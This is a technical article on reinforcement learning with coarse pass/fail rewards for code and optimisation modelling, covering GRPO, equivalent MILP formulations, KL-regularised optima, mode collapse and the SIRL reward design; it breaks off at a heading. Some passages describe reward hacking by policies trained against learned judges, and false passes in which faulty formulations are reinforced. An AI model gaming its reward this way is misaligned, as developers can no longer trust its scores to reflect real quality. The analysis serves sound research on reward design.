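# Coarse verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for code and formal modelling, and what they miss

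## How language models are trained on rewards that a machine can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. People don't have to grade the answers or write worked solutions for the model to imitate. Developers use the method where software can check whether an answer is right. In practice, this means mathematics with definite answers, programming, formal proof, and the translation of planning problems into mathematical models.

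The score is a *verifiable reward*: a training score that comes from a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker, and not from a human or a learned judge. The method took its present shape in about a year. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the training algorithm that most such systems now use, and *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the method its name, while describing it as a simplified form of existing techniques and acknowledging that earlier work had already used it for mathematics alone. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rewarded a model only for correct final answers and correct formatting, and saw its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. (That score is pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled output solves.)

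### One round of training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes from the preceding text. If you ask it the same question eight times, it will usually give eight different answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt, and training changes that distribution.

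*ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic training loop. The training program draws a question and samples a group of candidate solutions from the model. The question's verifier returns 1 for each solution it judges correct and 0 for the others. The program then takes a gradient step, a small change to the model's parameters that raises the probability of the solutions that scored 1 and lowers the probability of the rest, and repeats the process with another question. For the model with the AIME result above, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, and ran 10,400 steps, so the checker must have scored about 5.3 million outputs.

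The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which every intermediate token earns zero reward and the finished output earns a single number. A two-hundred-line program with one wrong comparison therefore gets the same kind of feedback as a one-word answer.

### What the checks look at

For mathematics, a rule compares the model's final answer with a stored one. The prompt tells the model to put its answer in a fixed place, for example inside a box. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the Tulu 3 team extracted the last number the model produced and matched it against the label. The reasoning that led to the number has no effect on the score.

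For code, the checker compiles the program, runs it on a set of inputs, and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this for problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and DeepSeek used the same method for R1. In the strict version, a program receives the reward only if it compiles, finishes within the time limit, and passes every test.

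Optimisation modelling needs a little more explanation. Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table takes 5 hours and brings in 80 euros, a chair takes 2 hours and brings in 30. The workshop has 40 hours this week and can sell at most 6 tables. The model's job is to turn this text into a *formulation*, a choice of variables, constraints and objective, and to write it as code for a *solver*, software such as Gurobi that finds the best solution of a mathematical model. The usual check has three stages:

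- the code has to run;
- the solver has to find a feasible solution, one that satisfies all the constraints in the code;
- the optimal value has to equal a stored label, up to rounding.

Here the label is 630 euros, from 6 tables and 5 chairs. A formulation that omits the limit on tables returns 640 and fails. The checker only compares the returned number with the label and does not check the constraints.

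Systems differ in the size of their rewards and in what they reward besides correctness, but these differences don't make the judgement of correctness any finer. Tulu 3 gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 10 for an output that never ended. DeepSeek added a format reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, and weighted it equally with the accuracy reward.

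### GRPO, and eight samples of which six pass

A raw score does not yet tell the training program how hard to push. A pass on a question that the policy nearly always gets right carries little news, while a pass on one that it nearly always gets wrong carries a lot. Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) handle this with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, which predicts how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, the algorithm from DeepSeekMath, drops the second network and uses the other samples for the same prompt as the yardstick. The *advantage* $A_i$ of output $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

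$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The sign of the advantage determines whether an output becomes more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. All the tokens in an output share the same advantage. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that one batch cannot move the policy too far. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

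Suppose a prompt asks for a function to find duplicates in a list, and six of eight sampled programs pass the tests. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives $0.25 / 0.433 \approx +0.58$ for each passing program and $-0.75 / 0.433 \approx -1.73$ for each failing one.

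One of the six programs that pass may compare every item with every other and become too slow to use on a long list, while another goes through the list only once, but both get +0.58. The two failures both get −1.73, even though one may be wrong only when the list is empty and the other may not be a program at all.

With rewards of 0 and 1 the whole calculation depends on a single quantity, the share $q$ of the group that passes, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) sets up the advantage in just these terms. A pass gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. For groups of eight this gives:

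| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

So a lone success on a hard prompt gets a strong push, and a lone failure on an easy prompt gets an equally strong push the other way. The exact figures depend a little on the software. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the estimate varies with the convention for the standard deviation, and if the program divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, the group with six passes gives +0.54 and −1.62. Paying 10 for a pass instead of 1 would change nothing in GRPO, because the mean and the standard deviation grow in step. (The Tulu 3 team trained with PPO and counted the drift penalty as part of the reward, so there the size of the payment did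 matter.)

### Groups that teach nothing

The top and bottom rows of the table show the groups in which all eight programs pass or all eight fail. In both cases, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is exactly zero. Neither group changes the model, except through the drift penalty if the objective has one.

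Groups in which every sample gets the same reward are common. If the policy solves a prompt nine times out of ten, all the samples in a group of eight will pass about 43% of the time, and if it solves a prompt one time in ten, they will all fail just as often. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used modification of GRPO, reports that the number of prompts with all samples correct keeps growing during training, so each batch holds fewer and fewer prompts that the policy can learn from. DAPO therefore samples more than the batch needs and discards every group that is all correct or all wrong. This filter removed 60.7% of the groups in the run in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a later project on mathematical reasoning with tools.

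An alternative is to keep sampling a single prompt until at least one sample passes and one fails. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many samples this takes. If each sample passes with probability $p$, the expected number is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$, which is 3 when $p = 0.5$, about 10 when $p = 0.1$, and about 100 when $p = 0.01$.

Filtering keeps the batches full, but the model learns nothing from the discarded groups. Filtering discards a group of eight correct programs whether they are identical or have very different running times, and a group of eight failed programs whether they are nearly correct or blank. The groups are uninformative only because the reward has too few values to tell their programs apart.

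### The case for coarse checks

A *coarse reward* is a verifiable reward with few possible values. It sorts outputs into a few classes and gives every output in a class the same score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines verifiable rewards as deterministic checks that return a whole number from 0 to a maximum K. The correctness check in the systems above has only two outcomes.

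Machine-checkable rewards have practical advantages over human preferences. Running a test suite takes some computing time, whereas collecting human preferences costs money for every comparison, and two raters may disagree. Apart from timeouts, the same output gets the same verdict each time, so a team can rerun an experiment knowing that the scoring has not changed.

Coarse checks are also harder to game. The usual alternative is a learned judge, either a neural network trained on human or machine preferences or a second language model prompted to give marks. A policy trained against such a judge for long enough tends to find outputs that the judge scores too highly. This is *reward hacking*, raising the reward in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. The DeepSeek team cited this risk, along with the resources needed to retrain neural reward models, as reasons for not using them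 on R1's reasoning tasks. The team did use preference-based rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

The Tulu 3 team tested the choice more directly by training on GSM8K with the verifiable reward alone, and then with a reward model's scores added to it. The verifiable reward alone did better, and the added scores seemed to bring in noise. This result covers one dataset and one family of models, so it does not show that a finer score always hurts. Anyone who proposes a finer reward has to answer a more general objection from Yang and colleagues, who argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they have fewer degrees of freedom, and that each added term gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

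Optimizing a machine-checked reward without limit is still risky. In the Tulu 3 experiments, models that drifted further from their starting point typically did worse on average across all benchmarks, even though the training reward simply checked whether answers were correct.

### What a coarse reward cannot see

The losses fall under three heads: ties among correct outputs, ties among wrong outputs, and false passes.

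The slow program and the fast one both got +0.58. Correct formulations also get equal rewards, even when a solver needs far longer for some than for others. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, with no drift penalty, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct outputs is equally optimal. A policy that always writes the worst correct program therefore can't increase its reward by writing better ones. The paper describes its result as a collapse onto one correct output, but the proof does not establish that.

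The drift penalty breaks the tie by keeping the policy close to the reference model, not by favouring quality. At the optimum, two outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model wrote slow passing programs four times as often as fast ones, so does the ideal trained policy. In practice, training may not preserve that ratio. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on very simple models in which each token depends only on the one before. For all eight randomly drawn starting models, the share of valid outputs climbed towards 1 while the variety of outputs fell towards zero. It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models, but a pass/fail reward does not steer such a collapse towards the better outputs. Quality can still improve indirectly, for instance when a tight time limit makes slow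 programs fail.

A pass/fail reward gives all wrong outputs the same score. The workshop formulation that omitted the limit on tables was one line short of correct, but it gets the same zero as code that does not run. If the group includes a passing output, training penalizes both failures equally. If no output passes, the policy learns nothing from the near miss. The second case matters most on hard problems, where passes are rare.

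DeepSeekMath contains an early hint that graded rewards help. It compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces every correct answer equally and never penalises a wrong one. GRPO did better, which the paper attributed to its ability to vary the strength of reinforcement and penalties. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because GRPO also penalised wrong answers. Its scores also came from a learned reward model rather than a pass/fail rule. Later systems kept GRPO but replaced the graded scores with zeros and ones.

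A **false pass** is a wrong output that the check accepts. Suppose a formulation of the workshop problem omits the requirement that chairs come in whole numbers. With 40 hours available, the best plan happens to be 6 tables and 5 chairs anyway, so the solver returns the correct 630 euros and the check accepts it. With 41 hours, the same formulation would give 5.5 chairs and 645 euros, when the best real plan earns 640. In training, the faulty formulation gets the same positive advantage as a sound one, so the policy learns to write more like it, whereas a tie only wastes information.

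*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines how much protection the drift penalty gives against hacks. Keeping the policy close to the reference model limits how much more likely a hack can become, so a hack that is rare in the reference model stays rare if the drift is small. But the penalty depends only on the two models, not on which outputs are really correct, so it holds back a newly discovered correct method just as it does a false pass.

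## Two correct formulations of one problem, and why the reward scores them the same

Suppose a company can open a site at a cost of 80 (in thousands of euros a year). The site could serve ten customers, of whom customers 1 to 3 bring in 30 each and the other seven bring in nothing. Let $z$ be 1 if the company opens the site and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_j$ be 1 if the site serves customer $j$ and 0 otherwise. The company wants to maximise

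$$30(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - 80z.$$

A closed site can't serve anyone, so the formulation also has to link the customers to the site. Modellers commonly write the link in one of two ways:

- formulation A has a single constraint, $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10} \le 10z$;
- formulation B has ten constraints, $x_j \le z$ for each customer $j$.

Both formulations are correct. If $z = 0$, each forces every $x_j$ to 0, and if $z = 1$, each lets the company serve any of the customers. They therefore allow the same plans, and the best plan in both is to open the site and serve customers 1 to 3, which earns $90 - 80 = 10$.

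A and B are *equivalent formulations*, which means they represent the same decisions and have the same optimal value on every valid instance of the problem. The workshop formulation with fractional chairs does not qualify, because it gives the right value on only some instances. A and B agree whatever the costs and revenues are, because the argument above used only the constraints.

### Why a solver finds B easier

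Both formulations are *mixed-integer linear programs* (MILPs), models with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. With eleven yes-or-no variables, a solver could try all 2,048 combinations, but with a hundred there are more than $10^{30}$. Solvers therefore start from the *LP relaxation*, the same model without the whole-number requirement, which they can solve quickly. Here it lets $z$ and the $x_j$ take any value between 0 and 1. Every valid plan is still allowed, so the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on the true one.

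In A, serving three customers in full requires only $3 \le 10z$, so the relaxed model opens three tenths of a site, pays 24 and collects the full 90, for an optimum of 66. In B, if three tenths of the site is open, it can serve at most three tenths of each customer. Opening a fraction $z$ brings in $90z$ and costs $80z$, so the best choice is to open the whole site, for a value of 10. B is the stronger formulation because its relaxed optimum is closer to the true one.

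The solver uses these bounds in *branch and bound*. It solves the relaxation, picks a variable with a fractional value, and creates two subproblems, with that variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It then repeats the process on each subproblem. It keeps the best whole-number plan found so far and drops any subproblem whose bound is no better than that plan. For A, the first relaxation gives 66 with $z = 0.3$, the branch with $z = 0$ gives 0, and the branch with $z = 1$ gives 10, so the solver needs three relaxations. For B, it needs only one, because the first relaxation already has whole-number values.

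The difference between three relaxations and one is negligible for a single site, but it grows quickly as sites are added. Suppose one model has twenty such sites, each with its own ten customers. The optimum is 200. In A, every site that the solver has not yet fixed adds 66 to the bound. Even if the solver starts with the best plan, it can't drop a subproblem with four or more unfixed sites, because those sites alone contribute at least 264, which exceeds the optimum. Plain branch and bound must therefore solve more than 260,000 relaxations with A, but still only one with B.

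Published models show the same pattern. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) compares two formulations of a problem in which players form groups and share the payoffs. Both have the same whole-number solutions. The weaker one uses a "big-M" term, a large constant that switches a constraint off, much as the 10 in $10z$ does here. On all 30 test instances, the stronger formulation's bound at the start of the search was tighter by 45% to 98%. The textbook notebook *Facility location problem* compares the two formulations of the site problem itself and finds that the shorter one takes longer to solve.

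The number of constraints doesn't show which formulation is stronger, though, since the stronger one has more constraints in the site problem and fewer in the game problem. Adding every strong constraint isn't always best either. *The Capacitated $p$-Location Problem with Territorial Coverage Constraints* (2026) keeps constraints like A's and adds ones like B's, but advises adding the latter only for each customer's cheapest facility, because a full set would overload the model.

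### When the solver repairs the model

Before starting branch and bound, commercial solvers run a *presolve*, which simplifies and tightens the model. During the search they add *cuts*, extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any real plan. In the site example, a solver that tries $z = 0$ in formulation A finds that every $x_j$ must be 0, which is the same information as $x_j \le z$. Adding the three constraints for the paying customers lowers A's bound from 66 to 10 and removes the difference between the formulations.

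Presolve can sometimes close the gap between a formulation's relaxation and its true optimum. *Presolving and cutting planes for the generalized maximal covering location problem* (2024) describes a presolve step that merges certain customers into one. In the paper's example, the ratio between the relaxed and the true optimum could grow without limit before the merge, and the two were equal after it. However, researchers designed this step for one family of problems, and a general solver may not have it. Comparing relaxations therefore shows only that a formulation might be slow, and a timed run is needed to confirm it. EfficientOpt provides such timings for correct models.

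### The same thing in constraint programming

Constraint programming solves similar problems without a linear relaxation. The solver keeps a list of possible values for each variable and deletes values that the constraints rule out, which is called propagation. When it can delete nothing more, it guesses a value, continues, and backtracks if the guess fails. A good model here has constraints that let the solver delete many values before it has to guess.

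The standard example is the requirement that a set of variables all take different values. A modeller can state it as one *global constraint*, a constraint over many variables that solvers handle with a dedicated algorithm, or as a separate inequality for every pair. *Text2Model* (Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda, 2026) shows both versions in MiniZinc, a modelling language that works with many solvers. One version loops over all pairs, and the other makes a single call to the built-in constraint of the solver Gecode.

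The two versions accept exactly the same solutions, but they can differ greatly in what the solver deduces from them. Suppose eleven talks need different rooms and only ten rooms are free. An algorithm that considers all eleven talks together can detect the shortage immediately. The 55 pairwise inequalities rule nothing out at the start, because any two talks can go in different rooms. A plain search that relies on them has to place nine talks before it reaches a contradiction, and it reaches 3,628,800 such dead ends before ruling out every timetable. This example has no solution, but the same shortage arises inside solvable problems whenever the solver's earlier guesses have used up too many rooms.

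Language models can write the weaker, pairwise version unprompted. *CP-Model-Zoo* (Crespin, Kostis and Schaus, 2025) reports ChatGPT's attempt at a puzzle in which 24 letters must go on the faces of four cubes so that each of 13 four-letter words has its letters on four different cubes. ChatGPT broke this requirement into smaller constraints where an expert would have used one all-different constraint per word. The output was not a correct model, because it had syntax errors and omitted the rule that each cube has six faces.

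The modeller can also add *symmetry breaking* to the cube puzzle, which means constraints that exclude copies of the same solution. Only their numbers distinguish the four cubes, so every solution appears $4! = 24$ times with the numbers shuffled. BUOY is one of the words, so the modeller can put B on cube 1, U on cube 2, O on cube 3 and Y on cube 4, which keeps exactly one of the 24 copies. The solver no longer has to explore 24 versions of each failed attempt, and the user loses nothing because the copies describe the same set of cubes.

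Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, say that a good constraint model has compact variables, global constraints and symmetry breaking. They add that modelling languages reformulate models automatically to some extent, but that writing an efficient model remains critical. Yet when they tested three language models, they checked only whether the resulting constraint models described the right problem and ran. Kadıoğlu and colleagues also measured whether the code ran and whether the solution was correct. Both studies used these checks for evaluation rather than training, but a reward built from them would score the two versions of the room problem the same.

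### What the checker returns for A and B

Here is how the two site formulations fare in the three-stage check for optimisation code:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| LP relaxation | 66 | 10 |
| Relaxations solved by plain branch and bound | 3 | 1 |
| Code runs | yes | yes |
| Feasible solution | yes | yes |
| Optimal value (label: 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |

The formulations differ only in the first two rows, and the check doesn't cover either of them. Testing on more instances would not distinguish the formulations, because equivalent formulations return the same value on every instance. Extra instances can only expose an incorrect model that passed, such as the workshop model with fractional chairs. A time limit would separate A from B only on instances so large that A exceeds it.

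With equal rewards, A and B also get equal advantages in GRPO, like the slow and the fast program that both passed.

### What training does with a tie

The drift penalty, where a system has one, is a weight $\beta$ times the *KL divergence* between the policy and the reference model, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

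$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, and $r(y)$ is the reward.

The best policy has an exact formula. Because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

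The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, since its values need not add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. This result predates training on verifiable rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) stated it for language models, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the algebra above. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that it holds for both human preferences and correctness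 checks.

For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the unknown $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \cdot e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 for any value of $\beta$, so the two outputs keep their original odds.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.25$ and that a reference model, asked about the site, writes the strong formulation B 4% of the time, the weak formulation A 36% of the time and something wrong 60% of the time. A reward of 1 multiplies an output's weight by $e^4 \approx 54.6$, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The weights for B, A and wrong outputs are then 2.18, 19.66 and 0.60, and dividing each by their sum gives the middle column of the table. The last column shows the optimum if B earns a bonus of 0.5 on top of its reward of 1.

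| | Reference model | Optimum, pass/fail reward | Optimum with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (B) | 4% | 9.7% | 44% |
| Weak (A) | 36% | 87.6% | 54% |
| Wrong | 60% | 2.7% | 2% |

The pass/fail reward raises accuracy, the usual measure of success, from 40% to 97%. But weak formulations still outnumber strong ones nine to one among correct outputs, so most of the model's outputs are now weak. The bonus reduces that ratio to about 1.2 to one.

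The effect of a bonus depends on its size relative to $\beta$. A bonus of $0.25 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.55$ would make the two formulations equally likely. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the same bonus of 0.5 would make the strong formulation more than sixteen times as likely as the weak one. If $\beta$ were 1, the weak one would still be more than five times as likely as the strong one. These figures hold for the plain objective. GRPO also divides rewards by the spread within each group, so the effective size of a bonus varies from prompt to prompt, but formulations with equal rewards remain tied.

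Researchers have described the constant odds in ways that sound contradictory. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself specifies a narrow range of outputs, because a correct answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the common ones at the optimum. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, start from the same formula and conclude that the objective adds no preference for one kind of correct answer over another. Both are right, because the optimum preserves the old imbalance without adding to it. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the reference model's tendencies were good, and for the site problem they were not.

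### Why common outputs gain more than their share

A policy that reaches the optimum keeps its nine-to-one odds in favor of the common formulation. Real training uses only a few samples per prompt, often with a weak KL term or none, and under those conditions the odds tend to rise further.

In a group of eight samples from the reference model above, the weak formulation appears 2.9 times on average and the strong one 0.3 times. Every passing sample gets the same advantage, so the weak formulation receives nine times as much reinforcement, and the odds in its favour widen beyond nine to one. To see why, suppose the policy stores one adjustable score for each formulation and makes each formulation's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The odds between two formulations then stay constant only if both scores rise by the same amount, but the weak formulation's score rises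 nine times as fast.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for training on expected reward alone, in the limit of very small steps. The log of the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, here not divided by the group's spread. If two outcomes have equal rewards and positive advantages, the likelier one gains on the other. In the site example, the equation gives a policy that is 97.3% correct, as before, with 95.7% weak formulations and 1.6% strong ones. The odds of a weak formulation over a strong one have risen from 9:1 to about 60:1. The strong formulation is rarer than it was before training, even though the checker rewarded it every time it appeared.

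The equation from Sinha and colleagues holds for the expected reward without the KL penalty, although they say it holds regardless of KL regularization. If the penalty is part of the objective and training follows that objective exactly, the policy ends at $\pi^*$, where the odds are the same as they were originally. The drift also slows as wrong outputs disappear, because the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero.

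However, a KL term does not remove the problem of small samples. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified version of training with the term in place. The program draws samples from the reference model, gives each correct one a reward of 1, and treats every output it has not seen as worth 0. They prove that correct outputs that start with a higher probability are more likely to gain probability. In the site example, a group of eight samples includes at least one weak formulation 97% of the time and at least one strong formulation 28% of the time. If the strong one is missing, it is treated like a wrong answer, and the resulting optimum has 0.2% strong formulations and 97% weak ones. Real training draws new samples at every step, so a single unlucky group does much less damage.

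Bad luck can still build up. Li and colleagues simulated a policy over 300 possible responses with two groups of correct ones. Even when the groups started out equally likely, chance differences in sampling made one more likely than the other, and the gap was larger with smaller samples. They then ran 900 trials with a KL term, at weights of 0.01 and 0.05, some of them starting with unequal groups. In 832 trials, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those recovered in the next 200 steps. The strong site formulation starts below that threshold, at 0.3 examples per batch of eight. The simulated rates may not carry over from a table of 300 responses to a language model, where reinforcing one output also changes the probability of similar ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026)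 reports the same pattern in a similar small simulation without a KL term, and explains that the rare group doesn't recover because training can't reinforce an output that the policy never samples.

The best evidence from a full-sized model comes from formal proof. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, using 32 samples per theorem and a KL weight of 0.02. The Lean proof checker gave each valid proof a reward of 1. Among the valid proofs sampled for the first 800 problems, those that were likely at the start had usually become more likely by the end of training, while the least likely almost never had. The trained model solved more theorems than the original with up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer with several hundred.

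Raising the KL weight to 0.10 stopped that decline, but the rare proofs still did not become more likely. He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser is the cause, because the GRPO objective gives equal credit for the same relative increase in the probability of a rare output and a common one. The amplification that Sinha and colleagues describe is a competing explanation, and the experiment does not show which is right. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also reports that the chance of solving a problem within many attempts falls with or without the usual KL term.

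Most of the proposed remedies reward rarity. He et al. reduce the reward of a correct output by up to a quarter if it is among the likelier ones in its group. Their model solved 8,065 of the 9,600 training theorems with this change, against 7,860 in their standard GRPO run. Most of the gain came from two other settings, a higher KL weight and two passes over each batch. A run with those settings but without the new reward solved 8,008. On school and competition mathematics, Li et al. found the change harmful. Their smaller model solved 16.4% of problems on the first attempt with it, against 24.8% with ordinary GRPO. GX-Chen et al. instead raise the rewards of rare good outputs until, at the optimum, they are as likely as common ones. In the site example, this increase is the bonus of 0.55. Lochab et al. add a penalty that pushes the policy towards making all correct outputs equally likely.

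For the site problem, all three changes would make the stronger formulation, B, more likely, but only because it happens to be the rare one. If the reference model wrote B nine times as often as A, the same methods would make the model write A more often. They can keep the model from ceasing to write a good formulation, which is useful if the user samples many formulations and times them all. To favour the better formulation because it is better, training needs a reward that depends on the solver's effort, such as SAGE, which rewards formulations that solve quickly.

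## SIRL, a model trained on the verdicts of an optimisation solver

In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model using the solver check described above, and believe they were the first to do so for optimisation modelling. Their method, SIRL, starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and trains it on 10,000 problems without worked solutions to imitate.

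For each problem text, the policy writes its reasoning, the mathematical model and Python code for Gurobi, in that order and each in its own tags. The training program extracts the code, runs it, and compares the objective value with a stored one. Running the code also produces an LP file, a standard text file that lists the variables, constraints and objective that the code built. This file contains everything needed to compute the LP relaxation, so a training program could use it to tell the two site formulations A and B apart. SIRL uses it only to read the direction of optimisation and the numbers of integer variables when making the labels, and to look for certain modelling techniques when awarding a bonus.

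### Labels chosen by vote

SIRL's labels come from language models. Chen and colleagues started from 686 cases in operations research textbooks and a list of 100 industry scenarios, had a language model write new problems from them, and had a model judge whether each new problem made sense. A model then answered each problem in ten "roles", and a weighted vote among the ten responses chose the label. The score of response $r$ is

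$$S(r) = \sqrt{\psi(O_r)} + \sqrt{\psi(D_r)} + \sqrt{\psi(N_{\text{bin},r})} + \sqrt{\psi(N_{\text{int},r})},$$

where $O_r$ is its objective value, $D_r$ is the direction (maximise or minimise), and the last two terms use its numbers of binary (0-or-1) variables and other integer variables. For each feature, $\psi$ counts how many of the ten responses agree with $r$, including $r$ itself. The general formula has a weight on each term, but Chen and colleagues set all four to 1. The objective value of the highest-scoring response becomes the label.

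In the workshop problem with 41 hours, the right answer is 640. Suppose four of the ten responses allow fractional tables and chairs and return 645, three are correct, two omit the limit on tables and return 650, and one contains a misread number and returns another value. A plain vote on the value would choose 645. But the three correct responses are among six that have two integer variables, so each scores $\sqrt{3} + \sqrt{10} + \sqrt{10} + \sqrt{6} \approx 10.51$. The fractional ones each score $2 + \sqrt{10} + \sqrt{10} + 2 \approx 10.32$, so the label is 640.

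If six responses make the fractional mistake and four are correct, the incorrect answer wins the vote by 11.22 to 10.32. The label is then 645, and training rewards the faulty formulation and withholds the accuracy reward from the correct one. Voting protects against mistakes that the voters make independently, but there is little reason to expect independence here, because all ten roles describe, in slightly different words, an optimisation expert who programs in Python and knows Gurobi.

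Chen and colleagues tested the voting method on five benchmarks with known answers. With ten responses from the 7B model, voting on the objective value alone gave the right answer 44.4% of the time on average, and adding the structural features raised this to 46.3%. The gain was largest on OptMATH, the hardest set, where the score rose from 9.8% to 16.6%. Most voted answers can therefore be wrong when the problems are hard for the model. These figures don't measure the error rate of the training labels, because the labelling process also sent failed code and infeasible models back for repair.

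The last filter may even have raised the share of wrong labels. To remove easy problems, Chen and colleagues dropped every problem on which a 32B model matched the label in at least eight of ten attempts. If the label is wrong and the 32B model usually gets the right answer, the model rarely matches the label, so the problem stays in. About 70,000 problems remained, and the 10,000 training problems are a random sample of those.

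### The two-stage reward

In the first stage of training, a response earns the sum of three rewards:

- 0.5 if it has all the required tags in the right order (one sentence of the appendix says 1, but the formula says 0.5);
- 1 if the code is executable;
- 2 if the objective value is within 0.01 of the label.

The second stage adds a bonus of 1 for a response that has the right answer and uses an "advanced" modelling technique. There is no separate reward for finding a feasible solution.

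A response in the right format can therefore score 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 or, in the second stage, 4.5. This scale has more values than pass/fail, but the scores below 3.5 only distinguish code that runs from code that doesn't. The workshop formulation that omits the limit on tables scores 1.5, and so does a runnable program for a different problem.

The bonus is the only part of the reward that distinguishes between correct formulations. The training program gives it when the answer is correct and the LP file contains at least one big-M constraint, binary variable or nonlinear term. Chen and colleagues introduced the bonus to encourage the model to take on problems that plain linear programming can't express.

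But the bonus depends on whether a technique is present, not on how it affects the solver. The two site formulations both have binary variables, so both earn 4.5, although A needs far more search than B once there are many sites. In the workshop problem, the natural formulation has two integer variables, one for tables and one for chairs. Neither is binary, so it earns 3.5. A modeller could instead replace the number of tables with six binary variables, one for each table that the workshop might make. The answer would be the same, and the formulation would earn 4.5. But the six variables are interchangeable, which creates symmetry that good modellers try to remove.

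The bonus can also make training push against correct answers. SIRL uses REINFORCE++, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average over a batch of responses to different problems, whereas GRPO compares it only with other responses to the same problem. Suppose that in the second stage 20% of a batch runs but has the wrong value, 20% is correct without a listed technique, and 60% is correct with one. The mean reward is

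$$0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 3.5 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 3.7.$$

The standard deviation is about 1.17, so the advantages, ignoring the KL penalty, are −1.89, −0.17 and +0.69. When a problem needs only a linear program, a correct one gets a small negative advantage, so training makes it slightly less likely.

### What the ablations establish

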